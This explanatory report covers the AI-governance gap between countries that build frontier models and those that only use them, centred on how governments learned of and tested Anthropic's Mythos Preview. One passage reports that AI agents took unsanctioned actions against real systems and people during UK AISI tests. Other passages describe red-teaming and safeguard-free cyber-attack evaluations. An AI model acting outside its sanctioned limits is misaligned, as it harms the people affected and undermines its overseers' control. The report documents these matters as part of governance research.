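# The gap in AI governance capacity between countries that build frontier AI and countries that only use it

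## How governments learn about AI risks and why safety institutions follow the developers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, make these models, while people in almost every country use them. Most governments must therefore manage the effects of products that companies abroad design, test and sell. How well they can do this depends on their governance capacity, which is the staff, money, legal powers, technical tools and access they can use to detect, judge and act on AI risks. This capacity differs greatly between countries, and part of the difference depends on where the developers are based.

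Governments agreed on a definition of "frontier" AI at the summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Their declaration, quoted in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This definition shifts as the technology advances, so legislators who need a fixed threshold use the amount of computation that goes into training. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), the European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, while California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26.

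### Builders, consumers and the countries in between

A building country is one where a frontier AI developer is headquartered and subject to national law. A consuming country uses frontier AI but hosts no such developer. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), academics at the University of Surrey, make much the same distinction between "producer" and "dependent" states. They say that about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems is in two countries.

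Even the two builders are not level. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, finds that American developers made every model at the top of its capability index since 2023, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. Below them the numbers fall away quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. ("Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier": a model can qualify through its citations or its historical significance.)

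Britain fits neither group well. Google DeepMind, one of the leading developers, is based in London, so many of its researchers work under British law. But Google, an American company, owns it, and Stanford HAI attributes DeepMind's research to Google when it counts models by organisation. Schwab and colleagues place Britain among their "AI middle powers", jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and must govern models from companies they can neither license nor tax. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but on outside estimates neither has reached the threshold of 10^26 operations. A lower threshold could make France and Canada count as builders.

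Some countries that only use frontier AI are rich. The same list of middle powers includes Switzerland, Japan and the United Arab Emirates as well as Kenya and Nigeria. Wealth does help, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates high-income countries as readier overall, but a rich country does not necessarily host a developer. A government can also get access to a model for testing without hosting its developer, as British officials do when they test American models before release.

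### Six routes to knowledge of a danger

A government can learn about a new model's dangerous capability in six ways. The table lists them from earliest to latest, although the order can vary from case to case.

| Route | What the government needs | When it learns |
|---|---|---|
| A developer under its jurisdiction tells it | Legal reach over the firm or a standing relationship with it, and an office that can receive the news | During development or soon after the discovery |
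| Its own staff test the model before release | The developer's consent or a legal right, skilled evaluators, secure handling of results | Before the public can use the model |
| A developer or another government briefs it | Trust, and a reason for the other side to share | Around the time of release |
| It reads published safety reports | Staff who can read them critically, and a developer that publishes | At release or later |
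| It tests a released or open-weight model | Evaluators and computing power, but no special permission | After release, sometimes by months |
| It sees harm at home | Police, regulators and courts that recognise the part AI played | After the damage |

Even when developers report directly to a government, which seems to be the strongest position for it to be in, how much it learns depends largely on what they must report. California's law attaches duties to "critical safety incidents". Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of that law with the EU's rules that found no duty to report near misses and no way to count together related incidents that each fall below the threshold. Even a country that builds frontier AI may therefore not learn of such events.

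Pre-release testing fills some of the gaps in what governments know about AI risks, because officials see the model's behaviour for themselves. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models for the government, reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during its tests. It recorded nineteen such events in ten runs. What evaluators can find also depends on their access. *AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024) distinguishes "black-box" access, where a tester sees only a model's inputs and outputs, from "white-box" access to its internal workings. It also distinguishes access before a developer's final tuning from access after it. The ordinary access that customers buy may be too limited for a thorough evaluation.

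A government can be briefed only if someone else decides to share information. The American developer Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model to selected organisations under Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. In response, Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) argued that AI governance had become a question of who gets early access and time to prepare.

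Any government can read the published research on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) collects the public science on capabilities and risks, though India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, warned in a foreword of "significant evidence gaps". Developers now publish less of the most important information about their systems. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time of several of their largest systems, so a government that relies on developers' publications learns only what they choose to disclose.

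Countries that build frontier AI and countries that only use it are closest to equal when they test models after release, especially open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. One week later, UK AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of the model's cyber skills, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, the leading American models completed 28.5 steps on average and Kimi K3 completed 17. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one try out of ten, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the results compare raw capability, not the products customers use. The American body, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has also assessed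 models from Z.ai, another Chinese company, as NIST records. When testing a Chinese model, the United States is in much the same position as any other foreign country, except that it has a team ready to start work.

A government that can test only open-weight models sees new capabilities months after they appear in closed models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports UK AISI's estimate that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* puts the earlier gap at six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber gap at six to seven months, and Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months in general capability since January 2026. UK AISI treats the gap as time for defenders with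 access to the most capable closed models to prepare before similar capabilities circulate without the same safeguards. Defenders without that access can do much less to prepare. Governments can also test closed models that are on general sale, but a developer or its home government can withdraw them, as Washington showed in June 2026.

Governments can learn about AI risks from harm in their own countries without cooperation from anyone abroad, and much existing law assumes they will learn this way. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, prohibitions address what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so enforcement begins once harm has occurred. For some harms, this is the earliest way to find out. If a system misallocates welfare payments in one country, officials there may be able to notice before the developer does, provided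 somebody is checking. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) argues that systems used in the Global South to allocate welfare or score children's risk escape almost all scrutiny, because the new safety institutes' mandates cover only frontier models.

### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and advises government. Araujo and colleagues describe a "first wave" of three institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, which have technical staff, a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. Their main work is evaluation. By 2024 the British institute was testing whether models could help with cyber-attacks, supply expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, or act on their own in ways that people might struggle to control. It also tried to bypass the models' safeguards.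 Besides evaluation, the institutes do research, help write technical standards, and connect governments with companies and with one another.

Variengien and Martinet note that the British institute's mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. This means learning about advances early and leaving others to act on them. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacks the power to act on its findings. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act and also does the work of a safety institute.

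National AI safety institutes followed a British model. In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and turned into the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November. The United States announced its institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network, although France, Italy, Germany and Australia had yet to name a body that would take part. Canada founded its institute in November 2024, India announced one in January 2025, and Australia did so in November 2025. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) records that the summits moved on to Paris in 2025 and to New Delhi in February 2026, the first in the Global South.

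The purpose of AI safety institutes shifted as more countries founded them. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025. In June 2025, NIST (2025) announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In October 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, by the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, warns that countries now founding institutes may be unable to copy the early ones, because they have fewer resources and face other risks, such as bias and low digital literacy. Iyer (2024) writes in *From Safety to Innovation* that an institute needs good relations with AI companies to get access to their models, but that those relations may compromise its independence.

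### Why institutes appear near developers

In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues found AI safety institutes or near equivalents in seven jurisdictions: Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. All are rich but only one builds frontier AI, so wealth explains the list better than hosting developers does. Institutes closer to the developers could do more, however. Only Britain had published significant evaluations and the United States had the most detailed plans, while Japan expected to rely on tests that others designed.

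The most obvious reason that safety institutions follow the developers is legal power. A state can fine or restrict a company on its territory, so the company has reason to agree even to a polite request. Araujo and colleagues think that government status probably helped the institutes negotiate access, since firms that refuse risk stricter rules later. The US government has used this power unevenly. CAISSI works through voluntary agreements, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and in September 2026 technology executives signed a voluntary framework for self-regulation at President Trump's invitation, as Leong (2026) reports in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*. Singapore has no such power over any frontier developer, yet it had already red-teamed a frontier model by September 2024, meaning that its testers attacked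 the model to find its failures. Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* reports this test and says that some developers worked with the British institute because, by their account, it did the best work. An institute can therefore gain access through competence without legal power, but only while the developer is willing.

Skilled people are also easier to hire where the companies are. The American institute recruited Paul Christiano, who pioneered a standard method of training models on human feedback, and the British one recruited Geoffrey Irving, a prominent safety researcher, and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Britain then opened an office in San Francisco to be closer to the talent. The EU's AI Office still had no head for its safety unit more than a hundred days after its launch. But having many researchers does not guarantee an institute. Stanford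 HAI found that Singapore and Switzerland have the most AI researchers and developers per head, yet Switzerland was not among the seven jurisdictions with an institute in 2024.

Computing power explains less than it seems to about why safety institutions follow the developers. It is unevenly distributed, and *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a census that divides the world into a "Compute North" that can develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mostly only run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) recommends that a proposed African institute secure advanced computing for evaluations. Yet a tester who reaches a closed model through the developer's own service needs little hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a figure from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre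 of about £65 for one full attempt at a simulated attack on a company. Building the simulation and interpreting the results takes specialists, and a government such as Kenya's would probably run short of them, and of permission, before it ran short of chips. Kimi K3 is different because it has 2.8 trillion parameters, so anyone who wants to test it independently must own or rent substantial machines.

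Some findings are too dangerous to circulate, and Variengien and Martinet point out that only government bodies with authority to handle sensitive information may be able to run certain national security tests. CAISI can draw on the Departments of Defense and Energy and on the intelligence agencies. An institute can exist without such ties, as Singapore's does at Nanyang Technological University. It is less certain whether a developer would trust a university institute with details of, for example, how a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

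Political demand for supervision fits the pattern worst. The United States hosts the most frontier developers but gave its institute $10 million for 2024/25, while Britain put an initial £100 million into its own. Host governments also want to protect the industry, and CAISI's tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". China hosts developers too, but the Chinese AI Safety Network had little government involvement when Araujo and colleagues examined it in 2024. Among countries that only use frontier AI, many in the Global South put access to AI infrastructure, data and computing power ahead of making their own rules, according to Chatham House, the London policy institute. Kenya and Nigeria are exceptions. Schwab and colleagues found that both were drafting some of the most demanding obligations on AI providers in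 their sample, although neither country hosts a frontier developer.

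## The order in which governments learned about Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it said it would not release to the public. The model proved unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that within a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Almost every government runs some of this software, but only a few heard about the discovery from Anthropic, and fewer still could check it.

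Any government that followed the technology press could have known about Mythos before 7 April. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that in late March security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files at public web addresses, including a draft post describing the model. Anthropic confirmed that the model existed and brought its announcement forward. But governments could not get an independent measurement of the model from the press, or a chance to try it on their own systems.

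### Why Anthropic withheld the model and who received it

Anthropic withheld the model because attackers could use its skills as easily as defenders could, and the company had no safeguards that would reliably stop them. Digital Watch reports that more than 99 per cent of the flaws also had no patch on the day of the announcement. The skills came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically for this work. Other developers were therefore likely to reach them too, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have a head start.

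Project Glasswing was meant to provide it. Anthropic chose members by how many people depend on their software. The eleven launch partners were the software and cloud companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Choosing members this way favours countries that make widely used software, and all eleven launch partners are American.

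Many of the partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so some private companies had first-hand experience of the model before most governments had heard what it could do. Digital Watch points out that no law required Anthropic to notify any government. The order in which governments learned therefore depended at first on Anthropic's choices and on the officials it already worked with.

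### The dates, in days after 7 April

In the table below, "told" means that Anthropic, or an official body it had briefed, gave a government information beyond the public announcement. "Could test" means that a public body had access to the model. Access by a company doesn't count, because it doesn't let the government of that company's country test the model. The last column gives the first published result from a government's own tests.

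| State | Told | Could test | First finding of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Before day 0 | By day 14; start unknown | Unknown |
| Britain | By day 6; exact date unknown | By day 6; start unknown | Day 6 |
| Germany | In talks by about day 6 | Not by day 6; later date unknown | Unknown |
| European Union | Unknown; told on day 53 or 54 that its cyber agency would get access | About day 56 at the earliest, with terms still under negotiation | Unknown |
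| India | Unknown; international briefing planned by day 41 | Unknown; Indian organisations joined on day 56 | Unknown |
| South Africa | Unknown; international briefing planned by day 41 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Brazil | Unknown; international briefing planned by day 41 | Unknown | Unknown |

Private conversations may have taken place in some of the cases listed as unknown, since neither Anthropic nor a cyber agency has much reason to announce every contact. The entries for South Africa and Brazil are based on their seats on the Financial Stability Board, the international body that received the briefing. Most African and Latin American states have no seat on the board, and every cell for them would be blank.

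### Washington heard first, but not every agency got the model

Before the release, Anthropic briefed senior American officials on the model's offensive and defensive capabilities. They included staff from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks, power plants and other essential services, and CAISI, the American testing institute. The Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve also met the heads of large Wall Street banks to discuss the risk, on 7 April itself according to Digital Watch.

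Two weeks later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), CAISI was reportedly testing Mythos and the National Security Agency was using it, even though the Department of Defense, which oversees that agency, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". CISA, which had lost more than a third of its workforce, did not have the model. Axios could not establish whether the turmoil at CISA had slowed its efforts to get access.

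The Federal Reserve waited much longer. It had helped warn the banks in April but was still asking for the model in mid-July, CNBC reported in *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). JPMorganChase, which the Federal Reserve supervises, had been a partner since the launch. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," the Federal Reserve's new chairman, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate. The United States was briefed before any other government because Anthropic is based there, but an agency still needed the agreement of the company and the rest of the administration to run the model.

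### What the British institute measured in April

Britain published the first government findings on Claude Mythos Preview, although Anthropic is not based there. The UK AI Security Institute released *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* on 13 April. MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026) confirms the date. Digital Watch states that no independent technical authority had access to the model before the announcement. If so, the institute tested it and wrote up the results in six days, which was possible only because it had been building such tests since 2023.

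The first of the evaluation's two parts used "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a practice system to retrieve hidden text. The institute ran the harder exercises five times per model, with a limit of 50 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of expert-level attempts. Until April 2025, no model had completed any exercise at that level.

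Each exercise tests a single skill, whereas a real attack joins many steps across several machines. For the second part, the institute therefore used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker needs 32 steps to get from reconnaissance to full control, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens. It was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Performance was still rising when the tokens ran out, so the institute expected a larger token budget to produce better results.

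The institute noted that its test networks had no human defenders and lacked security tools that real companies often run, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. They concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but they could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. In a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which imitates industrial equipment, the model got stuck in the office systems and never reached the industrial part, so the test showed little about its ability to attack machinery.

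Officials in any country could read all of this for free on the day it appeared, and for a government without a testing team it was the best independent evidence available. But the practical advice that followed from it was general (install updates, control who has access, keep good logs), and a ministry could not learn from it which of its own systems were weak. The findings also dated quickly. On 13 May the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

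### Most European cyber agencies had no access

In the week when Britain published, Politico asked officials at eight national cyber agencies in continental Europe what they knew about Mythos. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* summarises the answers. Only Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. Its head, Claudia Plattner, said the talks had given real insight into how the model worked, but the BSI could not test it. Gizmodo reports that a spokesperson for the Dutch agency told Politico the impact of the flaws was "difficult to verify". The survey relies on what the agencies were willing to admit, so it may understate private contact. It is still good evidence that access was rare, since an agency already testing the model would have had little reason to complain.

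The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, declined to comment on whether it was in contact with Anthropic. The European Commission's AI Office had a standing dialogue with the company but did not answer whether it covered Mythos. Anthropic had not put the model on the European market, which partly determined what the Commission could legally demand and how it negotiated.

The Decoder attributes the difference between Britain and its neighbours to technical competence. Anthropic was willing to deal with Brussels, having signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. But UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested at least 16 models, including three frontier models before their public launch, while the EU's AI Office had just over 125 staff in total and had struggled to fill senior posts. This explanation fits Germany well. Germany has a larger economy than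 Britain, and Anthropic is based in neither country, yet on day 6 the BSI was still asking how the model worked while Britain was publishing results. The explanation fits the American agencies less well, because CISA and the Federal Reserve do not lack expertise in their own fields.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the Commission over the weekend before 1 June that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, ENISA confirmed the talks but stressed that the two sides were still negotiating terms, including how much access the company would have to EU systems. Within weeks, a US export order had cut ENISA off, while some of the earliest testers kept the preview version, Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.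 It is unknown whether ENISA ran any tests before the order. In July the ESRB (2026), the EU board that monitors risks to the whole financial system, used Mythos as an example in a report on AI and cyber risk. The table includes only results from testing, so it omits that report.

### The American testing agreements of May 2026

On 5 May, four weeks after the announcement, the United States widened its access to unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* describes new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow CAISI to evaluate models before release and to continue testing and research afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements in August 2024, and MeriTalk notes that CAISI had since renegotiated both to match the Trump administration's priorities. The American government had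 a formal channel to Anthropic well before Mythos, which helps explain why it learned about the model so early.

Under the agreements, developers often give CAISI versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed, so that evaluators can test capabilities the safeguards would otherwise block. Testing can take place in classified settings, and experts from other parts of the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that developers had not released. NIST did not list those models, so the total does not show when the US government first reached a finding on Mythos.

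These agreements change little directly for a consuming country. NIST's announcement describes how information will move between companies and American agencies and does not provide for other governments to see the results. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its models will now also go to Washington for testing before release. CAISI's leadership has been unstable. CNBC reported that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months.

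### British banks waited while regulators compared notes

A government's testers could have access to Mythos while its banks did not. On 16 April Anthropic's head for Britain, Ireland and northern Europe, Pip White, said that British financial institutions would get Mythos "in the next week", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). In May, Computer Weekly's *AI cyber attack threatens global financial crisis, warns International Monetary Fund* stated that British banks had received it at the end of April, but this was true of very few of them, if any. On 14 July, day 98, the government's adviser on AI in banking, Harriet Rees, said that only a very small number had access, mainly the British arms of American lenders. The large British banks still had no date for getting it, according to Seers's *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up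 call*.

The US government caused part of the delay. In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Press reports attributed this to a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), and said that it was discussing new members with the government. So even when Anthropic was willing to share the model, the US government had a say in which foreign organisations received it and when.

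Retail Banker International reports that OpenAI gave nine British banks its own restricted security model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, and that UK AISI found it performed at a similar level to Mythos in the institute's tests. Anthropic regarded Mythos as more capable and in need of more caution. The presence of a second developer with a comparable product reduced any one company's control over access, though both developers are American.

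Financial regulators meanwhile tried to pool their knowledge through the Financial Stability Board. The board, chaired by Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. Its representatives discussed Mythos on 15 April, day 8, amid concern that financial systems outside the United States were at a disadvantage. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, said the board would share information "so that everybody is working with the right information", according to Claims Journal (2026).

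Bailey then asked Anthropic to brief the board's members directly. The plan became public on 18 May, day 41. The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board* adds that nobody had disclosed the date of the briefing, and that the briefing would not settle who could use the model. According to TechCentral, the invitation covered South Africa's representatives on the board, Reserve Bank governor Lesetja Kganyago and national treasury head Duncan Pieterse. Brazil and India also have seats. A central bank can learn from such a briefing that it should speed up its repairs, but not which of the country's payment systems would fail.

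The board's statements became firmer over the summer. After a meeting on 1 June, the Financial Stability Board (2026) named powerful frontier models as one of two new developments complicating financial risk, and warned that hurried or badly executed patches could add to the problems. In August Bailey wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, the group of large economies, asking governments to support safe and responsible release of such models as a priority (Financial Stability Board, 2026). The board also reaches about 70 jurisdictions outside its membership through six regional groups. Most African and Latin American central banks would probably hear of its work indirectly, through these groups.

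### The IMF's warning and the June extension

On 7 May the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned that emerging and developing countries "may be disproportionately exposed" to attackers who look for weaker defences, according to Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a paper by IMF staff (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), explains the reasoning in more detail. Banks in poorer countries run much the same cloud services and operating systems as banks elsewhere, so they share the same flaws. They have fewer people to install fixes, so known flaws stay open for longer. They also buy more of their specialised software from small suppliers, who tend to be slower to fix it.

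By then, organisations in other countries were closer to getting the model. On 2 June, day 56, Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and in most cases could affect more than 100 million people. The new members worked in fields including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and many supplied software to governments.

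The countries included Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain, India, Japan, South Korea and eight states in continental Europe, according to a Financial Times list that Capital Brief reproduces. The list has 15 names, so at least one country is missing. It includes no African or Latin American countries. Nearly all the listed countries are rich. India is the clear exception, and its large software industry and population fit Anthropic's criteria.

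A measure based on the number of people affected works against small countries. Most states have fewer than 100 million inhabitants. An attack on the only mobile-money network in one of them could stop trade across the country and still rank below a fault in a widely used phone app. Anthropic said it wanted to extend the programme's geographical reach much further.

### Does restricted release protect countries outside the programme?

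Countries with no member in Project Glasswing still had reasons to prefer it to a general release. Releasing Mythos publicly while most of the flaws were unrepaired would have given criminals everywhere a way to find them, and the places that install patches most slowly would have suffered longest. These countries also benefit from repairs to shared software. If Microsoft fixes Windows, an office in Lagos gets the fix, whether or not anybody in Nigeria has seen the model. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The June expansion included Swift, the messaging network banks use for international payments, according to The Free Press Journal, and a safer Swift benefits banks far beyond the 15 countries.

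Some critics doubted that the model was dangerous enough to justify the secrecy. According to Epoch AI, they argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe. This is a fair point against the most alarming claims, but a few weeks without a catastrophe are weak evidence, because intruders often stay hidden for months and a modest rise in successful attacks would be hard to see at first.

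The newsletter writer enamara (2026), in *One company's conscience is not a governance framework*, accepts the restriction but objects that it leaves out local systems. African banks gain when Amazon or Microsoft repairs its products, but they also run custom programs that connect cloud services to their core accounts, and no vendor is responsible for checking those programs. National identity databases, central bank systems and mobile-money networks are also outside the programme. Once similar models spread, attackers will have reason to target these local systems instead of the well-repaired shared software.

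It is hard to judge how exposed such systems are. In the IMF paper, Adrian and colleagues list AI's more limited effectiveness against custom-built systems as a mitigating factor, but they also write that advanced models can find flaws in old or specialised code, including code in programming languages that few human attackers know. If this remains true as models improve, obscurity will protect local systems less each year. The paper also identifies a weakness in the argument that patches protect everyone. A published patch can show attackers where the flaw was, so an institution that is slow to install it may be more exposed in the short term.

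There was little time for repairs. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. Kimi K3, the Chinese model whose attack skills UK AISI tested in July, appeared 100 days after the Mythos announcement. Once the weights of such a model are available, its developer can no longer choose who runs it.

The objection is to Anthropic's choice of members, not to its decision to keep Mythos from the public in April. A public release would have given attackers the same power over local systems as the systems' owners. Without one, Anthropic could still have admitted a few operators of national payment or identity systems, or asked an institute such as UK AISI to examine those systems for governments without testers. Either way, the recipients would have needed staff to fix the flaws the model found, and Anthropic described verification and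 patching as the bottleneck.

Operators outside the programme now have somewhat better options. Anthropic sells a scanning product based on its public models. On 6 October it also opened three levels of access to its more capable models for security professionals who qualify, with existing Glasswing members moving to one of these levels. The engineers who run a mobile-money service can therefore apply for themselves. It is not known how many in Africa or Latin America have applied or been accepted.

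## How India assessed a model it could not test

India had a better claim to early access to the model than most countries outside the United States. Companies around the world depend on software that Indian firms write and maintain. The country's instant-payment system, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), handles more than 18 billion transactions a month, according to ThePrint's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). India also had an AI safety institute. Yet Anthropic's first partners in April 2026 included no Indian organisation, and Indian officials spent the following months preparing for a model they could not run.

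### Advice to the banks in April and May

Within days, by 17 April, the Indian payment firms One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs had all asked Anthropic for the model so they could check their own systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). The Paypers reports similar requests from the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs UPI, and from Nasscom, the software industry's trade body.

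The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, consulted foreign regulators, Indian lenders and government officials. Its preliminary view, according to sources in Reuters' *India's central bank in talks with global regulators* (2026), was that Mythos could speed up the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. Regulators elsewhere had reached the same conclusion, which did not require access to the model.

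On 23 April the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, and the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, met the commercial banks. ThePrint quotes Sitharaman describing Mythos as something "about which not much is known". According to the official account, News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026), she asked the Indian Banks' Association to organise a joint response to attacks and told banks to hire the best security specialists available. Banks were also advised to report any suspicious activity immediately to the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government's cybersecurity agency. Binding directions that CERT-In issued in 2022 already required organisations to report many kinds of incident within six hours.

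Three days later CERT-In issued a high-severity advisory. ThePrint reports that it urged organisations to assume attackers could exploit any newly published flaw within hours, and to install critical patches within a day. The law firm Khaitan & Co (2026) notes that the advisory lacks the legal force of the 2022 directions, but that CERT-In has previously made organisations show they had followed such advice. The one-day deadline is hard for banks to meet because they cannot easily take their systems offline to patch them. On 25 May the agency added a longer blueprint for defending against AI-assisted attacks (JSA, *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team issues blueprint for reducing exposure*, 2026).

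*Assess Mythos Threat By June 30* (Kawale and Panda, 2026) reports that the RBI then asked banks and other regulated firms to compare their defences with the official advice by the end of June, and to have their boards approve the result. A consultant at EY India said the exercise included using AI to scan for weaknesses and simulate attacks. The AI available to nearly all of these firms was weaker than Mythos.

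### Tests with the models India could use

The substitute tests became public on 27 May. Officials said Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services, two of India's largest software companies, were checking their own products in secure environments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026). Infosys was preparing patches for Finacle, a program many banks use to run their accounts. According to The Paypers, both companies used Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model already available to them. CERT-In was separately testing Aadhaar, the national identity programme, and the systems that verify users of government services. Officials did not name the model it used.

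By July CERT-In had set up an isolated "war room" for this work. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, called it a dry run for Mythos. On 3 July Krishnan estimated that existing models could handle 60 to 70 per cent of the testing exercise, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). Ten days later, IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) gave the same figure as the share of Mythos's capability that those models offered. These claims differ, because a model can complete most of a list of checks and still miss the most serious flaws. Officials published no method for either estimate.

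The comparison depends heavily on what is measured, so "60 to 70 per cent" means little without a stated test. In the British institute's simulated company attack in April, Claude Opus 4.6, the version before 4.7, got 73 per cent as far as Mythos Preview on average, but only Mythos finished the attack. Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic's Mythos Despite Security Concerns* reports that companies with access said Mythos could identify tens of thousands of flaws, against about 500 for Opus 4.6, which would put the older model at 5 per cent or less. That figure is rough because the two models probably did not search the same code with the same budget.

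### What a weaker model can show

When a weaker model than Mythos finds a flaw, engineers can confirm it by reproducing the attack, and once they repair it, no model can exploit it. The work on Finacle could therefore protect many banks even if nobody at Infosys ever saw Mythos.

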